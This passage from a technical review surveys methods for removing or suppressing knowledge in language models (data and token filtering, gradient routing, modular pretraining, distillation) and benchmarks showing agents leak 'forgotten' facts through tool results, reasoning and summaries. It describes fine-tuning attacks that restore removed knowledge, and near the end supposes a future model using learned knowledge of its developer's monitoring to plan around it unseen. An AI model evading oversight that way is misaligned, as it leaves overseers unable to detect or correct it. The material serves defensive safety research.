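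An attack of this size took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a lack of computing power would hardly stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text is harder to get. The WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous text may be much harder to obtain.

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when asked about a biology paper whose abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at this, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

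Filtering also works better on facts than on behaviours. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, while a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

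Anthropic has tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment could not have shown a large effect. The study also suggests that tests on artificial documents may be a poor guide to choosing a filter. The classifier that did best on them slightly raised the hazardous score when the researchers added it as a second check. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

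### Leaving out words

If a long article on hospital management has one paragraph about treating an infection, a document filter has to drop the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label every token instead. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a term from medicine or from computer security.

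They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the text as context, but the model does not learn to predict them. In the other, they are also replaced with a placeholder, so the model never processes them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about a thirtieth of the normal amount after document filtering and less than a 7,000th after token removal. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They also lost a little knowledge of biology, but nothing noticeable in other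 subjects.

The advantage over unlearning was smaller when the models were retrained on medicine. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model with removed tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as a model edited with RMU, while a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. The result for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different subjects, edits and criteria for catching up, but a developer shouldn't assume that document filtering always brings a tenfold gain.

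Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from a model's training data made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model that never learned medicine to be bad at recognising them. After the same refusal training, this model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

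Labelling mistakes are the main weakness of filtering. When the researchers flipped a small share of the labels at random, it became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text, but the model then gets worse overall.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates normal training on filtered text with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. This is more than the relearning test requires of a successful edit. Stronger suppression somewhat reduces performance on other text, though the trade-off improves with model size.

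### Giving a subject its own weights

Filters make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Gradient routing instead trains the model on all the text and controls which parts of the network learn from it. Shilov and colleagues' version is called Selective Gradient Masking.

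Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the subject that may have to go. In the main experiment, which used English Wikipedia, the subject was biology. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token on its own. What happens next depends on the label of the article:

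| Article | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | In use, and training changes them | In use, but training leaves them as they are |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | In use, and training changes them |
| No label | In use, and training changes them | In use, and training changes them |

For a biology article, the software first computes the gradient for every weight as usual. It then replaces the gradient with zero wherever a weight is not reserved. If $\theta_b$ stands for the reserved weights, $\theta_o$ for the others, $g_b$ for the gradient on the reserved weights and $\eta$ for the step size, a simple training step on such an article is

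$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b - \eta\, g_b, \qquad \theta_o \leftarrow \theta_o$$

Because the reserved weights are switched off for other articles, the rest of the network learns to process those articles without them. After training, the developer sets $\theta_b$ to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of biology.

The method tolerates missing labels well. Once the reserved weights have specialised in biology, training on an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked into the rest of the network. If a data filter had missed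 the same 144 million tokens, the whole network would have trained on all of them.

On Wikipedia, they fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that drops biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also drops medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
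| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Selective Gradient Masking was as hard to undo as the strictest filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it made training about 5 to 6% less efficient. Some of its resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues checked this by comparing it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, and the advantage over the milder filter disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning. The models had only 254 million parameters, too few to give meaningful results on tests like WMDP.

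### A switch for each subject

A company that uses filtering to make separate versions of a model for the public, virologists and security experts has to train each from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), that produces all of them in one training run.

Each layer has a large core and one small module for each subject. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the layer turns its input $h_{in}$ into

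$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{in})$$

where $m_1$ is always 1 and the other $m_i$ are switches with the value 0 or 1. The experiments used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Four switches give $2^4 = 16$ configurations.

When the model trains on virology text, the software switches on the core and the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simple description in which only the module learns from this text while the core stays frozen. In the experiments on these subjects, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from it too, half of the time. Letting the core learn more often makes the model better at virology, but more of that knowledge remains after the developer deletes the module. On general text, the software switches on a random module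 in one batch out of five, so that the core gets used to working with and without modules.

Each model's score is the share of compute an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM and filtering both scored 0.99 on a topic they were supposed to keep. On a topic they were supposed to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Neither score is near zero, because general knowledge of English helps a model predict a story even on an unfamiliar topic.

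GRAM's results also came close to those of filtering on the four dual-use subjects, using a fifth of the compute that five separately filtered models would need. They stayed close across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deleting a module made a larger difference in larger models. Roland and colleagues ran the two largest sizes only once each, and GRAM's result on the retained subject at 5 billion parameters was inconsistent with the others.

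For comparison, Roland and colleagues applied MaxEnt to a finished model. This unlearning method trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on forbidden text. The model appeared to have forgotten the knowledge, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect. GRAM resisted the same fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. But this attack was light, using roughly a 600th of the text used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a stronger one to recover part of the knowledge.

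GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when only half of the training data had labels. On the subjects meant to be removed, where a lower score is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. When all the data had labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains the core on general text alone, then adds a small adapter for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

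Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The scores measure only next-token prediction, and nobody has shown how they relate to performance on real tasks. The protection depends on what the company does with the modules. If it deletes the virology module before releasing the weights, nobody can switch it back on, but if it keeps the module on its servers for approved users, someone who steals the whole model gets the virology knowledge too.

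### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All of this requires training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to separate out hazardous knowledge in models that already exist. REX works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. Further training then moves the hazardous knowledge into the copies and trains the originals to work without it. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a small amount of RMU to the hazardous knowledge that is left.

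In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4% and the MMLU score by about five points. After a further 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the biology score rose to 42.8%. With RMU alone, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

However, Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for that further training, so new biology knowledge could be stored in them, and deleted them again afterwards. People who download the public version don't have those experts, so their fine-tuning would change the remaining weights. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep improving its own model, but it doesn't show how well the released weights resist other people's fine-tuning. On another model, Intern-S2, the biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the experts back in place.

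### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to give the same probabilities as another, the teacher. Companies use it to make cheaper versions of their models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation also makes unlearning much harder to undo.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. This is close to the best result an edit that changes only behaviour could achieve. But when both models were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual one learned it far faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

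The likely explanation is that training changes weights only as much as needed to change the outputs, so most of what the bilingual model used for Korean could stay in place, unused. The fresh student never had any of it and didn't need to develop it to match the teacher's outputs.

In practice there is no perfect reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues used models edited with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU as teachers. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Training a student from nothing is expensive, however. A cheaper variant called UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the edited model:

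$$\theta_{start} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{edited} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to erase. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.30 \approx 0.22$. Distillation then repairs the damage, using the edited model from before the damage as the teacher.

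More damage gives more protection but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. Results were weaker on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88%, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too briefly, on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

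This method may be little different from data filtering. A teacher that behaves normally on harmless text and produces noise on hazardous text is in effect a classifier, and a student that copies it learns roughly what it would have learned from text filtered by that classifier. Needing only a few labels is not a great advantage either, because a developer could train an ordinary classifier on the same labels and use it to label the rest of the data.

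The objection is right about where the robustness comes from, since in both cases the final weights never learned the subject. But once a developer has decided to distil, filtering the text is not a full substitute for unlearning the teacher. The student copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so it can pick up traces of things the text does not contain. Suppose the developer removes every sentence that gives Odile Tarn's date of birth and keeps "Odile Tarn was born in Lyon". After "born", a teacher that has learned the date gives some probability to "on", and after "born on" it would continue with 14 March. An unlearned teacher passes on fewer of these traces. Unlearning the teacher first adds little cost for a company that was going to distil its model anyway. For a company that was not, the process costs 60 to 80% as much as retraining, which is a lot when filtering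 costs so little.

### Knowledge that does not come apart

All of these methods require deciding which knowledge to remove and which to keep, but some knowledge is both dangerous and useful. Roland and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines also helps to make biological weapons.

The damage falls mainly on subjects close to the removed material. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75% of the loss on MMLU, although they make up only 15% of the questions. Anthropic's filter, when set too strictly, mainly weakened the model in chemistry and biology. Filtering therefore affects largely the same people whom classifier gates wrongly block. A filter is worse for them in one respect, because the developer cannot correct it without more training.

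A model may also be able to use the data the filter kept to infer what it removed, much as it can infer a forgotten family relationship from related facts. More capable models should be better at this. So far, however, filtering and modules have both worked better as models grow, though the largest model in those comparisons had 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

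Modules ease the problem because an approved vaccine researcher can have the virology that the public version lacks, but they don't solve it. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap too much. Switching a module on or off also affects the whole subject, so the developer can give the researcher a fact about a virus or withhold it, but can't make it available for vaccines only. To do that, the developer still needs a guard that examines the request.

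## What does each approach miss when the model works as an agent?

In nearly all tests so far, researchers ask a model a question and check its answer. Many companies now use models as agents, which work in a loop. The model writes a step of reasoning and requests a tool, such as a web search or a database lookup. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. An agent can therefore use information that was never in its weights, and that information can appear outside the final answer.

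Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, put guards and weight edits through the same test on such agents.

### Where a secret can be and where it can appear

An agent can get a secret from three places. The secret may be in the weights because of training, in the prompt because the operator put it there, or in a store that the agent searches. The benchmark tests two kinds of store, a collection of text passages and a database with a record for each person. It then checks six channels for the secret:

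| Channel | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The steps the model writes before it acts |
| Tool call | What the model asks a tool to look up |
| Tool result | What the tool sends back, counted together with the call |
| Retrieval | The documents that a search returns |
| Answer | The final reply to the user |
| Summary | The reply to a follow-up request for a summary |

In the paper's example, an agent leaks the birth date of Jordan Avery, one of the benchmark's invented people, in a different place depending on where the date is stored. If the date is in the agent's weights, the agent reveals it in the summary. If it is in the prompt, the agent copies it into the answer, and if it is in the database, it appears in the tool result. A test that checks only the answer would catch only the leak from the prompt.

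### How the benchmark keeps score

The data cover 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer. The agent should forget 1,000 of them and remember the rest. Each experiment puts the secrets in exactly one place, so any leak must come from there. If $L_c(q)$ is 1 when channel $c$ shows the secret that question $q$ asks for and 0 otherwise, the leak rate over $N$ questions is

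$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \max_{c} L_c(q)$$

A question therefore counts as leaked even if only one channel shows the secret.

An agent that can no longer do anything has a leak rate of zero, so the benchmark ranks methods by a score that also covers their side effects:

$$K = (1 - \ell)(1 - |\Delta|)(1 - d)$$

Here $\ell$ is a version of the leak rate that gives partial credit for partial secrets, such as a city without the street. $\Delta$ is the change in how often the agent reveals facts about the people it should remember, and $d$ is the increase in the share of runs that fail to produce a proper answer. One weight edit on Llama-3.1-8B had a leak rate of 0.352, lowered the rate for remembered people by 0.46 and added 1 percentage point of failed runs. Its score is

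$$0.648 \times 0.54 \times 0.99 \approx 0.35$$

so it lost about as much for the damage to other people's data as for the remaining leaks.

An unprotected agent scores above zero because it doesn't reveal every secret. The benchmark gives no scores for settings where the unprotected agent reveals hardly any secrets, since there is too little to suppress.

### Leaks without any protection

The table shows the percentage of questions on which an unprotected agent revealed the secret. The first figure counts leaks in the answer only, and the second counts leaks in any of the six channels.

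| Place of the secret | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2 → 68.2 | 19.0 → 41.5 | 19.5 → 65.0 |
| Prompt | 19.2 → 22.3 | Too few leaks | 99.2 → 99.2 |
| Text passages | 20.3 → 60.2 | 16.8 → 34.5 | 37.5 → 61.3 |
| Database | 83.2 → 85.5 | 79.7 → 82.8 | 35.8 → 37.3 |

For secrets in the weights, the whole increase comes from the summary. The model writes the summary in reply to a separate request, so much of the increase comes from asking the model twice, which a tester could also do without an agent. For text passages, most of the increase comes from tool results, which only an agent has.

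When the secrets were in the prompt or a store, the Llama agent leaked them on 22 to 86% of questions, while the TOFU and MUSE tests showed no leakage. Those tests query only the model, and their results were correct for its weights, which did not contain these secrets. They also detected the secrets that were in the weights. A clean result on these tests therefore does not show that the whole system is free of leaks.

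Editing the weights cannot close this gap. If a company makes a model forget Odile Tarn but a customer's database still lists Tarn's date of birth, the agent can look it up. Deleting the record is the obvious remedy, and it is much easier in a database than in a model. Information is harder to remove from agents that save notes from past conversations. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested six such memory systems and found that they largely failed to forget on request.

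Yu and colleagues also tested eight unprotected models that they could reach only through commercial services. All eight leaked secrets from the prompt and from both kinds of store. Six of them return their reasoning along with the answer. When the secret was in the prompt, the reasoning contained it on 75 to 100% of questions. With Nemotron-3-Nano, the reasoning revealed the secret on 88.5% of questions, and the answer revealed it on 53.5%.

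### A filter that cleans only the answer

StaR, one of the guards in the comparison, filters revealing steps out of the agent's reasoning. In one run, the agent was asked when Robert Gill, another invented person, was born. It said it didn't know and looked up the record, which gave 17 March 1999. The filter then corrupted the date in the answer. A test that checks only the answer would count the date as forgotten, even though the true date was still in the tool result.

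Across all the database questions on Llama, the filter reduced leaks in the answer from 83.2% to 46.3%. Leaks in the tool result stayed at about 86%, as did the overall rate. The tool result had contained the secret just as often before, so the filter removed one copy and left the other in place. Yu and colleagues instead describe this as the secret migrating to another channel.

How much the remaining copy matters depends on who can read it. A user who sees only the answer gets a wrong date, but an employee who reads the agent's logs, or any other program that receives its full output, gets the right one.

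The next table shows Llama's leak rate across all channels with this filter and with ECO, the guard that adds noise to the embeddings of a flagged request. The last column shows what share of runs failed without protection and what share failed with ECO.

| Place of the secret | No protection | StaR | ECO | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 68.2% | 31.2% | 0.3% | 45% → 38% |
| Prompt | 22.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 66% → 91% |
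| Text passages | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.5% | 48% → 71% |
| Database | 85.5% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 9% → 73% |

StaR reduces leaks only where the secret has to pass through text that it filters. ECO acts earlier by corrupting the person's name, so the agent sends the database a garbled request and fails to retrieve the right record. This also explains many of the failed runs, although on Mistral-7B the failure rate for database questions rose only from 4% to 5%.

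Guards that alter the model's activations did worse. On Llama, they either left the leak rate almost unchanged or reduced it mostly by breaking the agent or making it forget everyone. In 97% of the broken runs, the agent planned the right lookup but then sent the tool a placeholder from its instructions instead of the person's name.

### Secrets in the weights

Yu and colleagues evaluate two sets of methods. The first has thirteen methods, including both guards and weight edits, each tested in the places it could reach. The second has twenty published methods, nearly all weight edits, tested only on secrets in the weights. One method appears in both sets, in two versions. ECO belongs to the first set and serves only as a reference for the second.

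The table shows scores for some of the twenty, along with ECO and a retrained reference. "Broken" means at least half of the runs failed either on the people to forget or on those to remember.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| FLAT | 0.763 | Broken | Broken |
| RMU | Broken | 0.726 | 0.530 |
| LoKU | Broken | Broken | 0.743 |
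| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |
| SimNPO | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| ECO | Broken | 0.911 | 0.920 |
| Retrained reference | 0.669 | 0.871 | 0.927 |

None of the twenty methods was shown to remove the secrets, and 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model ended with a broken agent. The "broken" label means less on Llama, because the unprotected agent already failed on 50.5% of questions, and ECO raised that rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

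Much of the damage may have little to do with forgetting. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues gave Llama a small set of extra weights trained on biographies of people it was supposed to remember. These weights alone made the agent fail on 93% of questions, because training on plain questions and answers had overridden the format it needs for using tools. The unlearning methods mostly train on similar text, and the researchers did not adapt them to agents. The scores therefore measure how well existing edits carry over to agents. An edit might do better if its retain set included some agent runs.

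When an edited agent still worked, other tests usually exposed the secret. Yu and colleagues gave Llama four possible values for each fact. The original model chose the right one every time, and a retrained model did so 11% of the time. Models unlearned with NPO or trained to say "I don't know" both still chose correctly 95% of the time. As an agent, the "I don't know" model revealed almost nothing, so its leak rate alone would have made it look like a success, but 98% of its runs failed.

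FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, is the hardest case to judge. The Llama model trained with FLAT never revealed a complete secret in any channel, even when the researchers reworded the questions. They also asked it to complete sentences about the people, which had made the original model reveal 70% of the secrets. The FLAT model gave plausible but wrong values, as a model never trained on the facts might. The benchmark includes no relearning test, so its results don't show whether FLAT removed the knowledge or only taught the model to withhold it. The FLAT model also kept only 73% of the correct answers about people it was supposed to remember.

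### The guard with the best score

Yu and colleagues report that ECO was the only method to achieve selective forgetting without a perfect detector built into the model. In their version, however, the software marked which questions concerned the people to forget, instead of leaving this to ECO's classifier, so the result is an upper limit for this kind of guard.

O3, another method in the comparison, shows roughly how much leakage detection errors cause. When a detector flags a question, O3 switches off the extra weights that hold the memorised facts. Llama leaked nothing with a perfect detector. It leaked on about 4% of questions when the detector was right 95% of the time, and on 35% when the detector guessed at random.

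ECO scores higher on Mistral than the retrained reference, even though the guard leaves the secrets in the weights. One reason is that the score compares answers about remembered people with the original model's answers, and a retrained model naturally answers some questions differently.

The score also misses a privacy problem. When the secrets were in a store, most of ECO's answers about people on the forget list named someone else and gave that person's true address, occupation or employer. The benchmark checks only for the value the question asked for, so it counts such an answer as a success. If it also counted secrets about other people on the forget list, ECO's leak rate for the stores would roughly double, to between 11% and 16%. With real customers, one person's deletion request could cause the agent to disclose another person's address.

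### Rankings that change with the model

A different one of the twenty methods ranked first on each model. Yu and colleagues also applied a stricter rule that required a method to preserve at least 80% of the correct answers about remembered people and raise the rate of failed runs by at most 20 percentage points. One method passed on Llama, six on Mistral and ten on Qwen. Only ELM passed on all three, and on Llama and Mistral it suppressed only about a third of the leakage.

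In a smaller comparison of six methods, the rankings on any two models had a correlation of at least 0.77, so a method that breaks one model will probably do badly on another. But the rankings differ mostly in which method is best, so a developer can't choose a method from results on someone else's model.

All three models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and unreliable as agents in some settings. The researchers have not tested whether a larger model would still work after the same edits. They also added the secrets by fine-tuning, which may make the secrets easier to remove than facts from the original training.

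The personal data are artificial too. A check with realistically formatted records covered only dates of birth in a database, but the results were similar. On Llama, StaR cut leaks in the answer from 99.4% to 1.4% but left leaks in the tool results at 99.4%. The questions were also fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to earlier replies, or combines fragments from several channels, could recover more than the benchmark measured.

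### Looking up what the model forgot

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that can find the forgotten information on its own. They used NPO to make Qwen-3-4B forget either the Harry Potter books or facts about famous people, then gave the model tools such as web search. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with the true answers.

| Model | Harry Potter | Famous people |
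|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| After NPO, no tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| After NPO, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and agent training, with tools | 15.8 | 47.5 |

With tools, the edited model revealed more about the famous people than the original did without tools. A retrained model could also look the facts up, so the result matters mainly when the developer has promised that the model will not reveal the information at all and other companies decide which tools to connect.

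The last row shows the researchers' partial solution. They let the edited model work through simulated tasks with tools and had another model grade each complete run. The model earned 1 point for a safe refusal, lost half a point for searching for the forbidden subject even if nothing leaked, and lost 2 points for revealing the answer. It also earned points for correct answers on other subjects, so it could not succeed by refusing everything. The training reduced leaks and had little effect on the knowledge about the books that the model was meant to keep. But it trains the model not to search for the forbidden subject, which is close to refusal training, and it may not carry over to tools that differ from those in the simulation.

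Adding memory can also change which edit looks best. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three edits on TOFU. When Qwen3-8B ran on its own, gradient ascent with a KL term on the retained data left the least overlap with the forgotten answers, at 16.8%. In an agent with memory and search, the same edit left the most, at 36.9%. The paper attributes such increases to memory restoring the forgotten knowledge, but also reports that the memory contained nothing about the forgotten authors. The score counts shared words, so part of the increase may come from the agent phrasing its answers more like the reference answers.

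### Knowledge in the reasoning

The Llama agent's reasoning never showed the secrets in its weights, but Llama-3.1-8B is not a reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to two of them and used another model to check their traces on hazardous WMDP questions. A trace counted as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one.

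| | 8B model: right answers | 8B: leaking traces | 14B model: right answers | 14B: leaking traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |

After RMU, both models answered only a little better than chance, but up to almost a third of their traces still contained something relevant. Starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning section, to make it skip that step, barely helped. Wang, Fan and colleagues' own method, R²MU, also scrambles the activations on reasoning text that the model writes about the forget set. On its own, the scrambling reduced the 8B model's score on mathematics and science problems to zero. Adding a term to preserve the activations on worked mathematics problems restored the score to 52.6%, compared with 52.7% before unlearning. They did not test whether fine-tuning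 or an attack would bring the knowledge back.

They also don't report how many traces the grader would flag for a model that had never learned the material. Such a model could still rule out a wrong option by common sense, so some of the 19.7% may not be surviving knowledge. According to *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), nobody has established that forgotten content appearing in the trace but not in the answer is in itself evidence of memorisation. Researchers tend to treat it as a sign that the weights still hold the content.

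Forbidden information in a trace is a leak if someone can read it, wherever the information came from. A company can hide the traces from its users or run a guard on them, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can read everything it writes.

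## Does blocking an answer count as forgetting?

Suppose someone asks two companies to delete a date of birth from their language models. One company adds a filter, the other edits its model's weights, and the date stops appearing in both services. Researchers disagree about whether the first company's model has forgotten the date, and they often disagree about the second company's model too.

### The case for judging by outputs

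Thaker and colleagues defend the filter by considering who has access to the weights. If the company released them before Tarn's request, an edit comes too late. If it never released them, people can reach the model only through the company's service and see only its outputs. A filter can produce the same outputs as an edit, so either can protect the date.

They add that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning to be harder to undo than a prompt or a filter, and that researchers had found ways around both approaches. They also say neither had been shown to meet legal requirements. Relearning tests have since supported them on most edits, but the best edits of 2026 resist retraining much better than the ones they had in mind.

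Thaker and colleagues' filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model. The researchers accept that this comparison may be useful in a strict audit, but a real user has no retrained copy to compare with, so a filter can fail the comparison without exposing Tarn's date.

The argument, like their experiments, assumes that users don't design attacks. It also leaves out the case where a company edits its model before first releasing the weights, when only the edit could protect the date. Even without the weights, someone who saved the model's old answers might compare them with the new ones and work out what the company had removed, whether it used an edit or a filter.

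### Who can still use the knowledge

Those who disagree point to people the filter does not stop, such as a thief who runs the weights elsewhere or a customer who fine-tunes the model, for whom only what remains in the weights matters.

The model itself may also use the knowledge. A future model might pursue a goal its developer did not intend, having learned in training how the developer monitors its models. It could plan around the monitoring without mentioning it in an answer, so a filter on answers would not catch this. Without that knowledge, the model would have to work out how the monitoring operates, perhaps in written reasoning that the developer can read. This is a reason to remove information that is hard to rediscover. The reason is much weaker for anything the model could easily infer, and a more capable model can infer more.

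It is less clear what would count as removal. Suppose a perfect tool cut every fact about Harry Potter out of a model and left everything around those facts intact. A little training on the books might then let the model recover the rest, and a relearning test would suggest that the facts had never been removed. Even if the test is too strict, an attacker could recover the facts in the same way, so the owner would still have a problem. The clearest example of this problem is an edit that replaces every fact with its opposite, since anyone who noticed could reverse the answers.

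A relearning test could also be too lenient. If someone found a way to make weights resist fine-tuning, an edit might hide the knowledge behind a password, and testers without the password would not find it.

### Intentions and levels

Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods, such as gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, aim to eliminate the knowledge from the model. Suppression-intended methods accept that the knowledge may stay and try to make the model behave as if it were gone. These include refusal training, in-context unlearning and ECO, but also RMU, which changes the weights, so not every weight edit is meant to remove knowledge.

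Ren and colleagues classify methods by their intent, but they also discuss evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge work like suppression. Their categories are therefore more useful for deciding what a developer should aim for than for judging what an edit has done.

To describe results, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels:

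| Level | State of the model | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | It does not produce the knowledge under ordinary prompts | Holds against casual users |
| Representation-level attenuation | The knowledge has less influence inside the model, but partial recovery may be possible | Makes recovery more expensive |
| True forgetting | It behaves like a retrained model, with no trace of the removed data inside | Holds even against someone with the weights |

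None of the families of methods they reviewed reaches true forgetting.

The two surveys disagree about which purposes require removing knowledge from the model. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues consider true forgetting the minimum for hazardous knowledge, attenuation the minimum for personal data, and suppression sufficient for copyrighted text. They differ largely because Ren and colleagues focus on what the developer has to achieve, while Shankar and colleagues focus on how much access an attacker might have. Suppression may therefore be enough for weapons knowledge if the weights stay secret, but not if an attacker can get them.

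### Testing a claim of erasure

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to do more than suppress facts about real people. An early version of the paper used the phrase "true erasure". The revised version claims only attenuation and explicitly does not promise that the deletion is irreversible.

Like LUNAR, which redirects activations towards a refusal, their method starts from the difference between two average activations, here one for questions about the person and one for other questions. This difference gives a direction specific to that person. When the activations are unusually strong in this direction, a small added module weakens that part of them as the model runs. The researchers then train a small set of extra weights to reproduce the resulting answers, so the model no longer needs the module.

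After the edit, Llama-3.1-8B named the person in only about 1% of its answers. The researchers also asked indirect questions that used nicknames, descriptions, other languages or several turns of conversation. These recovered information 63.9% of the time before the edit and 20.2% after it. Questions in other languages still recovered information 32.8% of the time after the edit. This falls short of forgetting, but there was no comparison with a model that had never learned about these people, so some of the remaining successes may be guesses.

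The evidence for attenuation comes partly from a measure called EL10. It adds up the probability the model gives to words associated with the person over the first ten tokens of an answer, then divides by the same total for the original model. The edited 8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.05. A 3-billion-parameter Llama never named the person after the edit but scored 3.06, so the associated words had become about three times as probable. This edit would have passed a test that checked only for the name.

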